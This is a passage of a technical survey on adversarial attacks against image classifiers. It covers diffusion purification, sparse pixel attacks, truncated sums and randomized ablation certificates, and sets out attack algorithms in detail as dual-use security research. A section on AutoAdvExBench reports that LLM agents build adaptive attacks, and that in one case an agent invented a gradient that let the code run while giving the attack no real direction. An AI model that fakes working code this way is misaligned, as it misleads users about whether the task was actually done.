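| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 91.80% | 7.03% | 92.19% | 16.80% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 74.22% | 12.11% | 77.02% | 29.69% |

DiffPure's majority accuracy of 39.45% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 42.75% that Du and colleagues found by averaging over 50 purifications. Two independent attack programs produced similar results, although the classifiers differed. The worst-case figure of 17.19% matters only where attackers can try again, as spammers can.

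DiffPure's designers argued that denoising moves an attacked image back toward natural images. Kassis and colleagues responded that the attacker's gradient passes through the denoising network, so the attack can steer the denoising. The network's weights stay fixed, but the attacked input changes its output at every step. HGD had the same weakness, though its gradient was much easier to compute.

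Researchers disagree about whether EOT is the best way to handle the purifier's randomness. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging gradients over all purifications can mislead an attack, so their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. When Kassis and colleagues reran it with corrected gradients, it did about as well as averaging on DiffPure under a majority vote, leaving 38.28% accuracy. On GDMP it did worse, leaving 25.39% accuracy, while averaging left 16.80%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* cites a test in which removing uncertainty about the purifier's random choices reduced accuracy to 16.8%.

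Kassis and colleagues also tried an attack that changes neighboring pixels smoothly. It learns a separate smoothing filter for each pixel and limits the result by LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. Under a majority vote, the attack cut DiffPure's accuracy to 3.13% or less on CIFAR-10 and to 0% on ImageNet. Its changes survive denoising because they spread widely, which makes them almost the opposite of sparse changes.

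### The cost of an attack

Attacking a diffusion purifier takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, an attack with 100 steps, ten draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw runs the network 100,000 times per image, not counting the runs needed to compute gradients.

Attacks take longer on ImageNet. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) measured 4.13 seconds for one DiffPure purification in *NADD*, using an H100, a fast data-center graphics processor. An attack with 100 steps and 16 draws per step would take about 1.8 hours per image for the forward runs alone if it processed the draws one at a time. Kassis and colleagues process draws in parallel and stop when an attack succeeds, which made some of their CIFAR-10 attacks up to 41 times faster.

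The computation required limits the size of evaluations and gives researchers a reason to use fewer attack steps, fewer draws or approximate gradients. Kassis and colleagues used 256 images per dataset, so the majority accuracy of 39.45% has a margin of error of about six points.

### Why BPDA's identity stand-in fails

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on filters, JPEG compression and diffusion purifiers. The tests used 500 ImageNet-style photographs, a ResNet-50 classifier and dense perturbations limited to 4/255. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded after purification. The last column shows the paper's own attack, which follows the gradient through a short diffusion chain and averages over random draws.

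| Purifier | PGD on the bare classifier | BPDA with EOT | Gradient through a short diffusion chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8% | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |

BPDA with the identity did well against the filters but poorly against DiffPure, and the way each purifier changes ordinary images explains the difference. Filters and JPEG return something close to the input, so the identity is a reasonable approximation. DiffPure makes larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the identity's gradient doesn't match what the purifier does.

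A one-pixel example shows how large the mismatch can be. Suppose the original pixel is always either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Given a noisy value $x$, the ideal denoiser returns

$$D(x)=\tanh(4x)$$

At $x=0$, a small change in the input changes the output by four times as much. At $x=0.8$, where the denoiser returns almost exactly 1, the output changes by less than 3% of the input change. BPDA with the identity uses a derivative of 1 at both points, so it underestimates the first effect and greatly overestimates the second. With many pixels, these errors can point the attack in the wrong direction.

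The comparison is less direct than it appears in the table. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed the adaptive attacks on a substitute diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested all the other purifiers on the resulting images instead of fitting a separate BPDA attack to each one. But Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure directly and found the same weakness. On CIFAR-10, BPDA left 72.27% accuracy under a majority vote, while the exact gradient left 39.45%.

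The substitute also reduces the computation an attack needs, because the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through the full DiffPure chain. The attack in the last column didn't use DiffPure's gradient, but it still defeated DiffPure on 63.6% of images and took 2.3 minutes per image. The other adaptive attacks timed took between 2.2 and 5.0 minutes.

An attacker can also train a better stand-in for the purifier. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, did this for purifiers that compress an image with one neural network and reconstruct it with another. They trained a third network to imitate the whole process and used its gradient in BPDA. Their two most effective attacks were this one and PGD with the purifier's own gradient.

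Even these attacks succeeded less often against compressors designed to produce realistic images. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy was 0.98% with an ordinary learned compressor and 11.83% with a related one that adds plausible texture. With the MRIC compressor, increasing the realism setting raised accuracy from 26.68% to 39.00%. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes attacks harder, and that gradient masking doesn't explain the difference. But their attacks normally used only ten steps, so longer attacks might reduce these accuracies.

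### Newer diffusion purifiers

NADD adds more noise than DiffPure and corrects the image during denoising to keep it near the original. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, with purification taking 1.08 seconds. As the earlier table shows, more noise should also weaken sparse changes relative to the noise, unless the correction brings the altered pixels back.

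Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, report much higher accuracy with a purifier that repeatedly adjusts the image to fit a diffusion model. At each step, it denoises the image at a high and a low noise level. The high-noise result $u_c$ removes more of the attack, while the low-noise result $u_f$ preserves more detail. The purifier then moves the image toward

$$u_c+\gamma(u_f-u_c)$$

where $\gamma$ controls how much detail it restores. One version also uses a learned model of adversarial changes. Under the smooth attack from DiffBreak, that version kept 90.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a DiffPure variant fell to 0%. This test used 64 images and averaged three trials.

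The simpler version had 88.27% accuracy at 8/255 when the attack approximated the gradient through the repeated adjustments. Accuracy was 71.09% on a sample of 128 images when the attack used the gradient through the full process. The version with the learned attack model still had 87.50% accuracy under this stronger test. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that omitting second derivatives can severely inflate the measured robustness of such purifiers. They also removed a step that could have blocked the attacker's gradient, and accuracy fell by only one or two points. The checks are careful, but the defense's designers ran them, and earlier diffusion purifiers lost much of their reported accuracy when others attacked them.

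*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tests purifiers in front of a vision-language model that chooses products on a rendered shopping page. A non-adaptive attacker could change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255. Divide-and-Conquer, a diffusion purifier that adds extra noise to regions important to the model, kept 85.0% accuracy. JPEG, color rounding and random noise kept at most 40.0% at settings that reduced clean accuracy no more than Divide-and-Conquer did. A uniform noise level worked as well as adding extra noise to the important regions, which is discouraging for purifiers that try to locate a concentrated attack.

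Purification can also erase useful details. When Divide-and-Conquer shrank photographs to 256 × 256 pixels before purifying them, clean accuracy on questions about text in the photographs fell by 35.7 points. A full-resolution version reduced it by only 4.0 points. Fine strokes of text, like altered pixels, are small and often high in contrast, so a purifier that removes altered pixels may also damage text.

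### Tests with concentrated changes

Kassis and colleagues suggest that diffusion purifiers resist ordinary attacks when a majority vote decides the label because noise dilutes large changes to individual pixels. Their evidence comes from attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 or 4/255, so those changes were large only compared with neighboring ones. This evidence doesn't show that noise would dilute the change from flipping a pixel from black to white.

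The closest available test uses an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all absolute changes. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) includes its own diffusion purifier and two older ones in its comparison on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Defense | Clean | L1 attack | Dense L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DiffPure | 92.50 | 44.30 | 42.20 |
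| ADBM | 91.90 | 49.60 | 47.70 |
| DBLP | 94.8 | 64.4 | 58.4 |

All three purifiers did slightly better against the L1 attack than against the dense one. Four adversarially trained classifiers in the same comparison had 64% to 71% accuracy under the dense attack but 8% to 12% under the L1 attack. This is some evidence that denoising helps against concentrated changes, although a weak L1 attack could produce the same result. The dense result for DiffPure is close to those of Du and colleagues and of Kassis and colleagues, so at least the dense attack seems reasonably strong.

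An L1 budget limits the total change to an image, not the number of pixels changed. A total change of 10 could flip ten channel values completely or change 1,000 values by 0.01 each, and the accuracy figures don't show which kind of change the attack made. A limited search found no adaptive or non-adaptive test of a diffusion purifier with a pixel budget, so the number of pixels an attacker must change to defeat DiffPure remains unknown.

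## Attacking a purifier within a pixel budget

Some other purifiers, like diffusion purifiers, lack a strong test with a pixel budget. The adaptive attacks on median filtering, pixel deflection and ME-Net were also dense, and the sparse Fourier defense is the only one that a sparse attack clearly broke.

### Why a dense break may not carry over

Athalye and colleagues note that only the threat model restricts an adaptive attacker. If designers claim only that their purifier resists changes to $k$ pixels, a dense attack does not test that claim.

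A simplified classifier shows how dense and sparse attacks can have different results. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.9 on a CIFAR-10 image, and each of the 3,072 channel values affects the lead in proportion to a fixed weight. The dense attacker can change every value by 8/255, while the sparse attacker can change all three values of 20 pixels by 0.5 each.

| Weights | Lead lost to the dense attack | Lead lost to the sparse attack |
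|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for every value | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 for the values of 20 pixels, 0.001 for the rest | 0.28 | 3.00 |

With even weights, only the dense attack succeeds, and a sparse attacker would need more than 60 pixels. Concentrating the weights reverses this, so that only the sparse attack succeeds. A purifier that erases isolated specks but lets faint changes through can make the whole system behave more like the even-weight case, even if the classifier alone resembles the concentrated one.

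Experiments confirm that resistance to dense changes doesn't ensure resistance to sparse ones. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, tested four CIFAR-10 classifiers that others had trained to withstand changes of 8/255 in every value. Their clean accuracy was 85% to 92%, but changing 20 pixels reduced it to between 5% and 7%. For purifiers the question runs the other way, since the dense attacks already succeed and a sparse attack might not. Settling it requires running a sparse attack on the purifier and classifier together:

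$$\max_{x'}\; L\big(f(p(x')),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_0\le k$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss and $y$ is the correct label.

### Choosing pixels and values together

How useful a pixel is depends on the color the attacker gives it and on which other pixels change. Sparse-PGD therefore optimizes positions and values at the same time. It keeps a planned change $u_i$ and a score $s_i$ for every pixel, and applies the planned changes only at the $k$ pixels with the highest scores:

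1. Start with random planned changes and random scores.
2. Apply the changes at the selected pixels, run the purifier and classifier, and compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the change in each channel value.
3. Move the planned changes a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.
4. Update each score in proportion to

$$S'(s_i)\sum_c g_{ic}\,u_{ic}$$

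where $c$ runs over the color channels and $S'$ is the slope of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Select the top $k$ pixels again.

5. If the label is still correct and the selection has not changed for three steps, draw new random scores.

The product of gradient and change in step 4 is similar to the one CW-L0 uses to decide which pixel to freeze. Unlike CW-L0, which freezes pixels permanently, Sparse-PGD can drop a pixel and select it again later. Sparse-PGD has two versions. One updates planned changes only at the selected pixels, which refines the current selection. The other updates them everywhere, so that an unselected pixel already has a useful color when its score rises. Zhong and Liu recommend running both.

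Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, don't fix the budget in advance. Their attack searches for the smallest number of changes, using a smooth approximation of the count:

$$\|\delta\|_0\approx\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},\qquad \sigma=0.001$$

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. The approximation has a gradient, but it tends to leave many tiny changes, so the attack also deletes small ones:

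1. Start with no changes. Compute the gradient of the loss plus the smooth count, with the count divided by the number of values in the image. This loss falls to zero once the label is wrong, and from then on only the count matters.
2. Rescale the gradient so that its largest entry has size 1, take a step that lowers the total, and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Reset every change smaller than a threshold $\tau$ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
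4. Raise $\tau$ slightly if the label is wrong, and lower it slightly if the label is right. Shrink the step size.
5. Repeat, normally 1,000 times, and return the successful image with the fewest changes.

σ-zero counts channel values, whereas Sparse-PGD counts pixels. An attacker with a pixel budget would have to modify σ-zero to keep or delete all three channels of a pixel together.

Both attacks need a gradient through the purifier, either exact or approximated with BPDA and EOT. A poor approximation weakens a sparse attack more than a dense one, because it can lead the attacker to choose the wrong pixels as well as the wrong colors.

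### Searching without a gradient

Sparse-RS needs only the classifier's output scores, so a purifier without a gradient poses no special obstacle. To attack with a budget of $k$ pixels, it does the following:

1. Pick $k$ random pixels and set each color channel to 0 or 1 at random.
2. Swap some of these pixels for other random ones, restoring the old pixels and giving the new ones random colors.
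3. Run the purifier and classifier, and keep the swap only if the correct class's lead has fallen.
4. Repeat, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on, until the label changes or the queries run out. The usual limit is 10,000.

*Sparse-RS* explains why random swaps can work well with a calculation for a linear classifier whose pixels are either on or off. Suppose there are $d$ pixels and the attacker wants any $k$ of the $M$ most damaging ones. If each query swaps one pixel, the expected number of queries is

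$$(d-k)\,k\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{1}{(k-i)(M-i)}$$

With 1,000 pixels, finding ten of the 100 most damaging takes about 311 queries, fewer than testing every pixel once.

Some purifiers would still require changes to the search. The attack compares each candidate with the lowest lead seen so far, so if the purifier is random, one lucky draw can produce a lead that no later candidate beats. The attacker should therefore average several draws per candidate. Sparse-RS also tries only eight colors, which is a problem against AEPecker. With the thresholds used earlier, white is the only one of the eight that AEPecker never marks. The search could settle on white pixels, but it would never find a moderate value such as 0.69 unless the attacker added more colors.

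### Changing groups of pixels to beat a median filter

The query calculation assumes that the effects of changing individual pixels add up, but with a median filter they don't. In a perfectly flat region, changing one pixel has no effect after 3 × 3 filtering, so an attack that tests pixels one at a time ranks them all as useless.

Gradients can also be misleading in a nearly flat region. Suppose the nine values in a window run from 0.200 to 0.240 in steps of 0.005, with a median of 0.220. The median pixel has a derivative of 1, so Sparse-PGD would estimate that raising it to white adds 0.78 to the output. But the next value becomes the median, so the output rises by only 0.005. Raising four pixels to white lifts the output to at most 0.240, while raising a fifth lifts it to 1.

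Random search has trouble here too. If an attacker places 20 pixels at random in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that some 3 × 3 window contains five of them is roughly one in 5,000. Sparse-RS can't build such a group gradually in a flat region, because it rejects swaps that leave the lead unchanged. It would do better at edges, where one or two changed pixels can survive, and in textured areas, where a single change has a small effect. A search confined to those places may find an adversarial image but could overestimate how many pixels an attacker needs.

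The remedy is to select groups of pixels instead of single pixels. One version of Zhong and Liu's attack does this, though they designed it to create patches, not to defeat filters. It scores positions, and each selected position lets the attack change a 3 × 3 block or any other chosen pattern. The gradient for a position's score is the sum of the estimated contributions of all the pixels in the pattern.

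An attack through a median filter should work much better if it can change whole 3 × 3 blocks, because the filter window at a block's center then contains only pixels the attacker controls. Gradient steps raise the median pixel until another takes its place, then raise that one, so the output can climb to white. Each block uses nine pixels of the budget, and if all nine turn white on a dark background, five remain white after filtering. Near an edge, a pattern of two adjacent pixels would use less of the budget. A random search can make the equivalent change by moving small clusters instead of single pixels.

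It is unclear how much an attacker loses by clustering pixels. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier without a purifier, Zhong and Liu's combined attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% with 20 freely placed pixels and to 1.7% with two 3 × 3 blocks. On a classifier trained to resist scattered pixels, clustering helped the attacker: accuracy was 61.7% with 20 free pixels, 46.7% with two 3 × 3 blocks and 26.7% with one 5 × 5 block.

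Results differ on large photographs. With 10,000 queries on ImageNet, 50 free pixels produced error rates of 98.2% and 95.8% on two ordinary classifiers, while a 20 × 20 patch, which has eight times as many pixels, succeeded on 87.8% and 79.5% of images. Several small groups of pixels might do better than a single square. None of these tests included a median filter.

### Success rates without a purifier

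Zhong and Liu combined both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in sparse-AutoAttack, running each for up to 10,000 iterations. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 changed pixels, about 2% of the image. It includes the most robust classifier trained against each of the L-infinity, L2 and L1 attack types. The Sparse-PGD column uses whichever version lowered accuracy more.

| Attack used in training | Clean | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Combined |
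|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 84.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| L2 | 91.8 | 15.8 | 18.8 | 14.1 |
| L1 | 80.7 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| PGD₀, an older sparse attack | 90.0 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Sparse-PGD | 89.8 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

Neither type of attack is always stronger. Sparse-PGD did better on the classifiers trained against L1 and L2 attacks, but on the one trained against Sparse-PGD, it missed many adversarial images that Sparse-RS found. Zhong and Liu attribute such gaps to gradient masking, which occurred here even though the classifiers had no purifier. The classifier trained against PGD₀ kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD₀ but only 4.5% under the combined attack. A purifier tested with only one sparse attack could likewise appear more robust than it is.

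Changing 200 pixels, or 0.4% of the image, reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 83.0% to 0.0% on 224 × 224 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The accuracy of a classifier trained against Sparse-PGD fell from 86.2% to 61.2%.

Many purifiers were tested against older attacks that are much weaker than Sparse-RS. With 50 changed pixels on one ordinary ImageNet classifier, a variant of JSMA with full access to the gradient produced an error rate of 42.6%, while Sparse-RS produced 98.2% without the gradient. Pixel deflection's high accuracy against JSMA is therefore weak evidence that it would resist stronger sparse attacks.

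σ-zero needs very few changes. For half the images, it had to change no more than 16 and 9 pixels, respectively, on two robust MNIST classifiers. On four robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, the median was between 11 and 32 channel values, and on an ordinary ImageNet classifier it was five. These medians include images that the classifier already mislabeled, which count as needing no changes.

Cinà and colleagues also compared the three attacks at fixed budgets, with 1,000 steps for the gradient attacks and 2,000 queries for Sparse-RS. On the ordinary ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 100 channel values, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images, Sparse-PGD on 95.4% and Sparse-RS on 89.3%. σ-zero led in most of the other comparisons, but Sparse-RS was slightly ahead on one MNIST classifier at the smallest budget and Sparse-PGD on one CIFAR-10 classifier. The main comparison included no classifiers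 trained against sparse attacks, the kind in which Zhong and Liu found the worst gradient masking.

An attack's success rate can differ greatly depending on whether its budget counts pixels or channel values. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against L1 attacks, Sparse-RS produced an error rate of 81.0% by changing 24 pixels but only 38.3% by changing 24 channel values.

### The few runs through a purifier

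The main experiments with Sparse-PGD, σ-zero and Sparse-RS do not include a median filter, an inpainter or a diffusion purifier. Of the purifiers in earlier sections, only the Fourier defense was tested against a full adaptive sparse attack. AEPecker was tested with a search that used gradients from the classifier alone.

*Sparse-RS* comes closest to attacking a purifier when it tests two MNIST classifiers, ABS and Binary ABS, that rely on reconstruction. For each prediction, they search for the settings of a generative network that best reproduce the digit, using 50 gradient steps and 1,000 repetitions. They aren't strictly purifiers because they don't pass a cleaned image to a separate classifier, but they pose a similar problem for an attacker because computing a gradient through the whole search takes too much computation.

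An earlier query attack that could change 12 pixels produced error rates of 31% on ABS and 23% on Binary ABS. With the same pixel budget, Sparse-RS raised them to 55% and 51%, using 10,000 queries and five restarts. The test covered only 100 images, but the increase is large enough to show that both systems were less robust than the earlier results suggested.

The same approach would work on a diffusion purifier, but it would take a lot of computation. At 4.13 seconds per DiffPure purification, 10,000 queries run one at a time would take about 11.5 hours per ImageNet photograph, before any averaging over random draws. Many images would need fewer queries if the purifier were weak. A median filter or AEPecker takes very little computation to clean an image, so computing time doesn't justify skipping the attack on those defenses.

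### Can AI agents build the attacks?

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could build the adaptive attacks that Tramèr and colleagues (2020) had considered impossible to automate. These agents are language models that can read files, write and run code, and revise their work based on the results.

The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defenses from published research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to return attacked versions of them. Carlini and colleagues count a defense as broken if its accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. They divide the work into four steps:

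1. Get the defense to run on an image and return class scores.
2. Make the whole system differentiable.
3. Check that a single gradient step (FGSM) is useful.
4. Turn that step into a repeated attack such as PGD.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first step for 31 of the 51 research implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. When a defense ran but the agent couldn't make it differentiable, the cause was almost always a non-differentiable component, which many purifiers have. In one case, the agent invented a gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels, which let the code run but gave the attack no useful direction. Old software was another obstacle. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of the machine learning library TensorFlow.

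Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher success rates with newer models in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published that July. The table gives the share of defenses broken.

| Agent | Simplified code | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

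Some of these defenses already had published breaks, which the models might have seen in training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not improve its success rate much. The benchmark also uses simplified versions of some defenses, so a successful attack does not always prove that the original is broken.

These results contradict the 2020 claim if it means that only people can design adaptive attacks. It could still be true that no single fixed attack works on every defense, since the agents write different code for each. The 37% probably understates what agents can do now, because models have improved considerably since July 2025. A limited search found no later results for image defenses. For attacks on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents discovered new algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. *Auto-ART* (2026) proposes a successor to AutoAdvExBench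 that would use code written after the models' training data ends.

AutoAdvExBench tests only dense changes, with limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 on MNIST. Adding a pixel budget would mean replacing the attacks in the last two steps, but the earlier steps of running the defense and finding a gradient would stay the same. Sparse-RS would not need the gradient, so an agent could have tried it on all 31 defenses that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got running, including the nine that the model could not make differentiable.

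## Discarding inputs with a provable bound

Truncation and randomized ablation also discard part of the image, but they provably limit what any attacker within the pixel budget can do. Truncation drops the most extreme terms from a weighted sum. Randomized ablation classifies many copies of an image, each showing only a few random pixels, and returns the most common label.

### Truncated sums

A linear classifier multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and picks one of two labels according to the sign of the total. If input values have no limit, an attacker can reverse the sign by changing a single input. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, note that no linear classifier then does better than guessing. They replace the sum with a truncated inner product. It sorts the $d$ products from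 largest to smallest, $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge s_d$, and leaves out $k$ at each end:

$$\langle w,x\rangle_k=\sum_{i=k+1}^{d-k}s_i$$

Suppose a classifier has five inputs and $k=1$, and a positive total means "cat". The attacker changes the first input so that its product falls from 0.5 to −10.

| | Products | Full sum | Truncated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
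| First input changed | −10, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.2 | −9.3 | 0.3 |

The full sum turns negative, but the truncated sum stays positive because it leaves out the −10. It also leaves out the unaltered 0.4, so the attack still has some effect.

No other single change would do more damage in this example. An attacker with $k$ changes does best by making the $k$ largest products extremely negative. Truncation removes these $k$ products and the $k$ largest of the rest, so the lowest possible result is the sum of all the original products except the $2k$ largest. If that sum is positive, an attacker with $k$ changes cannot alter the label.

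Delgosha and colleagues prove a more general bound. If the attacker changes at most $k$ inputs and $k<d/2$, then

$$\big|\langle w,x'\rangle_k-\langle w,x\rangle\big|\le 8k\,\max_i|w_ix_i|$$

The largest product on the right comes from the original image, so the bound doesn't depend on how extreme the attacker's values are. An altered product stays in the sum only if at least $k$ others are as large or larger. The attacker controls at most $k-1$ of those, so at least one is unaltered. The same argument applies at the lower end, so no altered product that stays in the sum can exceed the largest original product in absolute value.

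The bound is loose. In the example, it allows a difference of 4 while the full sum is only 1.2, so it can't prove the label safe, although the direct calculation can. With $k=10$ on an MNIST image, the bound can prove a label safe only if the full sum exceeds 80 times the largest product, which requires the 784 products to average more than a tenth of the largest.

### Optimal in the limit

Delgosha and colleagues also study how close truncation comes to the best possible defense. They assume two equally common classes, with each input drawn from a normal distribution around its class mean. Their classifier first discards inputs that would do more harm than good under attack (filtration), then truncates. If the inputs vary independently within each class, the classifier's error rate approaches the lowest achievable rate as the number of inputs grows.

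Filtration requires a difficult search over sets of inputs. In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) avoid this search by choosing the weights that work best under attack, a choice that adversarial training approximates. They prove that truncation with these weights tolerates nearly as large a pixel budget as any classifier could, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of $d$.

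The theorem applies only to error rates between $0.16+1/\ln d+\sqrt{2/\ln d}$ and 0.5. For an MNIST image, the lower end of that range is 0.86, so the range is empty, and it stays empty until an input has about seven billion values. The theorem also assumes that input values vary independently, which neighboring pixels in a photograph don't. It is a reason to try truncation on images, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the results.

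### Truncation in neural networks

In their MNIST network, Beliaev and colleagues replaced every weighted sum in the first layer with a truncated one. The bound limits the error in each sum, but later layers can amplify the errors, so the network has no certificate.

They attacked it with Sparse-RS and let altered pixels take values up to 100 times beyond the normal range. An image file can't store such values, but they match the theory's assumption that values have no limit. Without truncation or adversarial training, the network failed completely when one pixel changed. Truncation alone kept some accuracy until the attack could change 13 pixels.

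Beliaev and colleagues then trained networks on ten-pixel attacks, with and without truncation that drops ten values at each end. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, first with 300 queries per attack and then with 5,000.

| Dataset | Pixels changed | Adversarial training alone | Adversarial training and truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 0.0, 0.0 | 95.5, 93.0 |
| MNIST | 5 | 0.0, 0.0 | 93.6, 81.8 |
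| MNIST | 8 | 0.0, 0.0 | 85.9, 58.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 64.5, 39.7 | 77.7, 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 52.9, 26.4 | 70.7, 53.1 |

Truncation hardly affected clean accuracy, which was 98.7% on MNIST and 87.3% on CIFAR-10. But the attack was limited to 5,000 queries, half the usual limit for Sparse-RS, and robust accuracy was still falling as it used more queries, so the true robust accuracy is probably lower than reported.

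Truncation's advantage on MNIST also shrinks when altered pixels have to stay in the normal range. Beliaev and colleagues measured this with the Pointwise Attack, which adds salt-and-pepper noise until the label changes, then restores as many pixels as it can while keeping the label wrong. With the expanded range, the attack had to change a median of 17 pixels with truncation and 1 without. In the normal range, the medians were 21 with truncation and 13 without.

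Beliaev, Delgosha and colleagues (2024) simplified the design in the journal version, which has the same title. The network multiplies each pixel value by its own learned weight, sets the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest products to zero and passes the rest to an ordinary image classifier. This takes less than 25% more computing time than the classifier alone.

They compared truncation alone, adversarial training alone and both together on 100 images from each dataset, using Sparse-RS with 500 queries and $k=50$. Each method helped by itself, and the combination did best. They then ran a stronger Sparse-RS attack with 12 changed pixels, 10,000 queries and five restarts. The best networks, which combined both methods, kept 50% accuracy on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10. The reconstruction-based classifier ABS had kept 45% on MNIST in the same kind of test.

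Adding truncation to adversarial training did not improve robustness to the Pointwise Attack on MNIST. Beliaev and colleagues explain that many MNIST pixels are already black or white, so altered ones don't stand out when the products are sorted. Truncation therefore shares some of the weakness of a purifier that looks for extreme values.

One result suggests that the attacks were too weak. The networks with $k=50$ had higher robust accuracy when altered pixels could range from −50 to 50 than when they had to stay between 0 and 1. A wider range can't weaken the best possible attack, so the search must have missed adversarial images. Beliaev and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the larger search space.

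They did not design an adaptive attack, because they considered Sparse-RS strong enough. But they acknowledge that an attacker who knows the weights could choose changes that truncation doesn't remove. Such an attacker could also use gradients, which pass through truncation as they do through the sparse Fourier defense. Neither version of the paper includes a gradient attack.

### How randomized ablation works

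Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain a bound on the label itself. Their method makes many copies of an image, keeps $r$ randomly chosen pixels out of $d$ in each copy, and replaces the rest with a special value that means "no information" and differs from every color, including black and white. A network trained on such copies labels each one, and the method outputs the most common label.

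The proof depends on how often a copy contains an altered pixel. There are $\binom{d}{r}$ ways to choose which pixels to keep. If the attacker has altered $k$ pixels, $\binom{d-k}{r}$ of those choices avoid all of them. The chance that a copy contains at least one altered pixel is therefore

$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{d-k}{r}}{\binom{d}{r}}=1-\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{d-r-i}{d-i}$$

(Levine and Feizi write $k$ for the number of kept pixels and $\rho$ for the number of altered ones.)

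Keeping the same pixel positions in the original and attacked images gives two identical copies unless those positions include an altered pixel. Identical copies get the same label, so the attack can change the label only on copies that include an altered pixel. No label's share of the votes can therefore change by more than $\Delta$, and a label with more than $0.5+\Delta$ of the votes on one image must keep more than half on the other.

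For an MNIST image with 45 pixels kept and eight altered,

$$\Delta=1-\frac{739\cdot738\cdots732}{784\cdot783\cdots777}\approx1-0.62=0.38$$

The winning label therefore needs about 88% of the votes. If it has 90% on the original image, it keeps at least 52% after any eight-pixel attack. With 85%, it is guaranteed only 47%, so the method can't certify the image for eight pixels. Even a unanimous vote can't certify 12 pixels at this setting, because $\Delta$ is then 0.51.

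There are about $4\times10^{73}$ ways to keep 45 of 784 pixels, so nobody can count every vote. Levine and Feizi classify 1,000 random copies to find the leading label and another 10,000 to estimate its share. They use a lower limit on that share that is correct with at least 95% probability. As a result, the leading label needs about 88.4% of the sampled votes instead of 87.8%. The certificate still has a small chance of being wrong, which more copies can reduce.

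A defender can apply this test to an image that may already have been attacked. The original image differs from the received one only in the pixels the attacker changed, so if the received image's label is certified for eight pixels, the original had the same label unless the attacker changed more than eight. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the usual procedure as accepting certified predictions and abstaining on the rest. It also notes that a missing certificate doesn't show that an attack exists.

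### How many pixels ablation certifies

Levine and Feizi summarize their results with a median certificate, the largest pixel budget for which the method both correctly labels and certifies at least half the test images. The table shows their MNIST results for different numbers of kept pixels. The last column gives the share of votes that the formula requires for eight altered pixels.

| Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Median certificate | Votes needed for eight pixels |
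|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none | 55% |
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 pixels | 60% |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 pixels | 69% |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 pixels | 88% |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 pixels | impossible |

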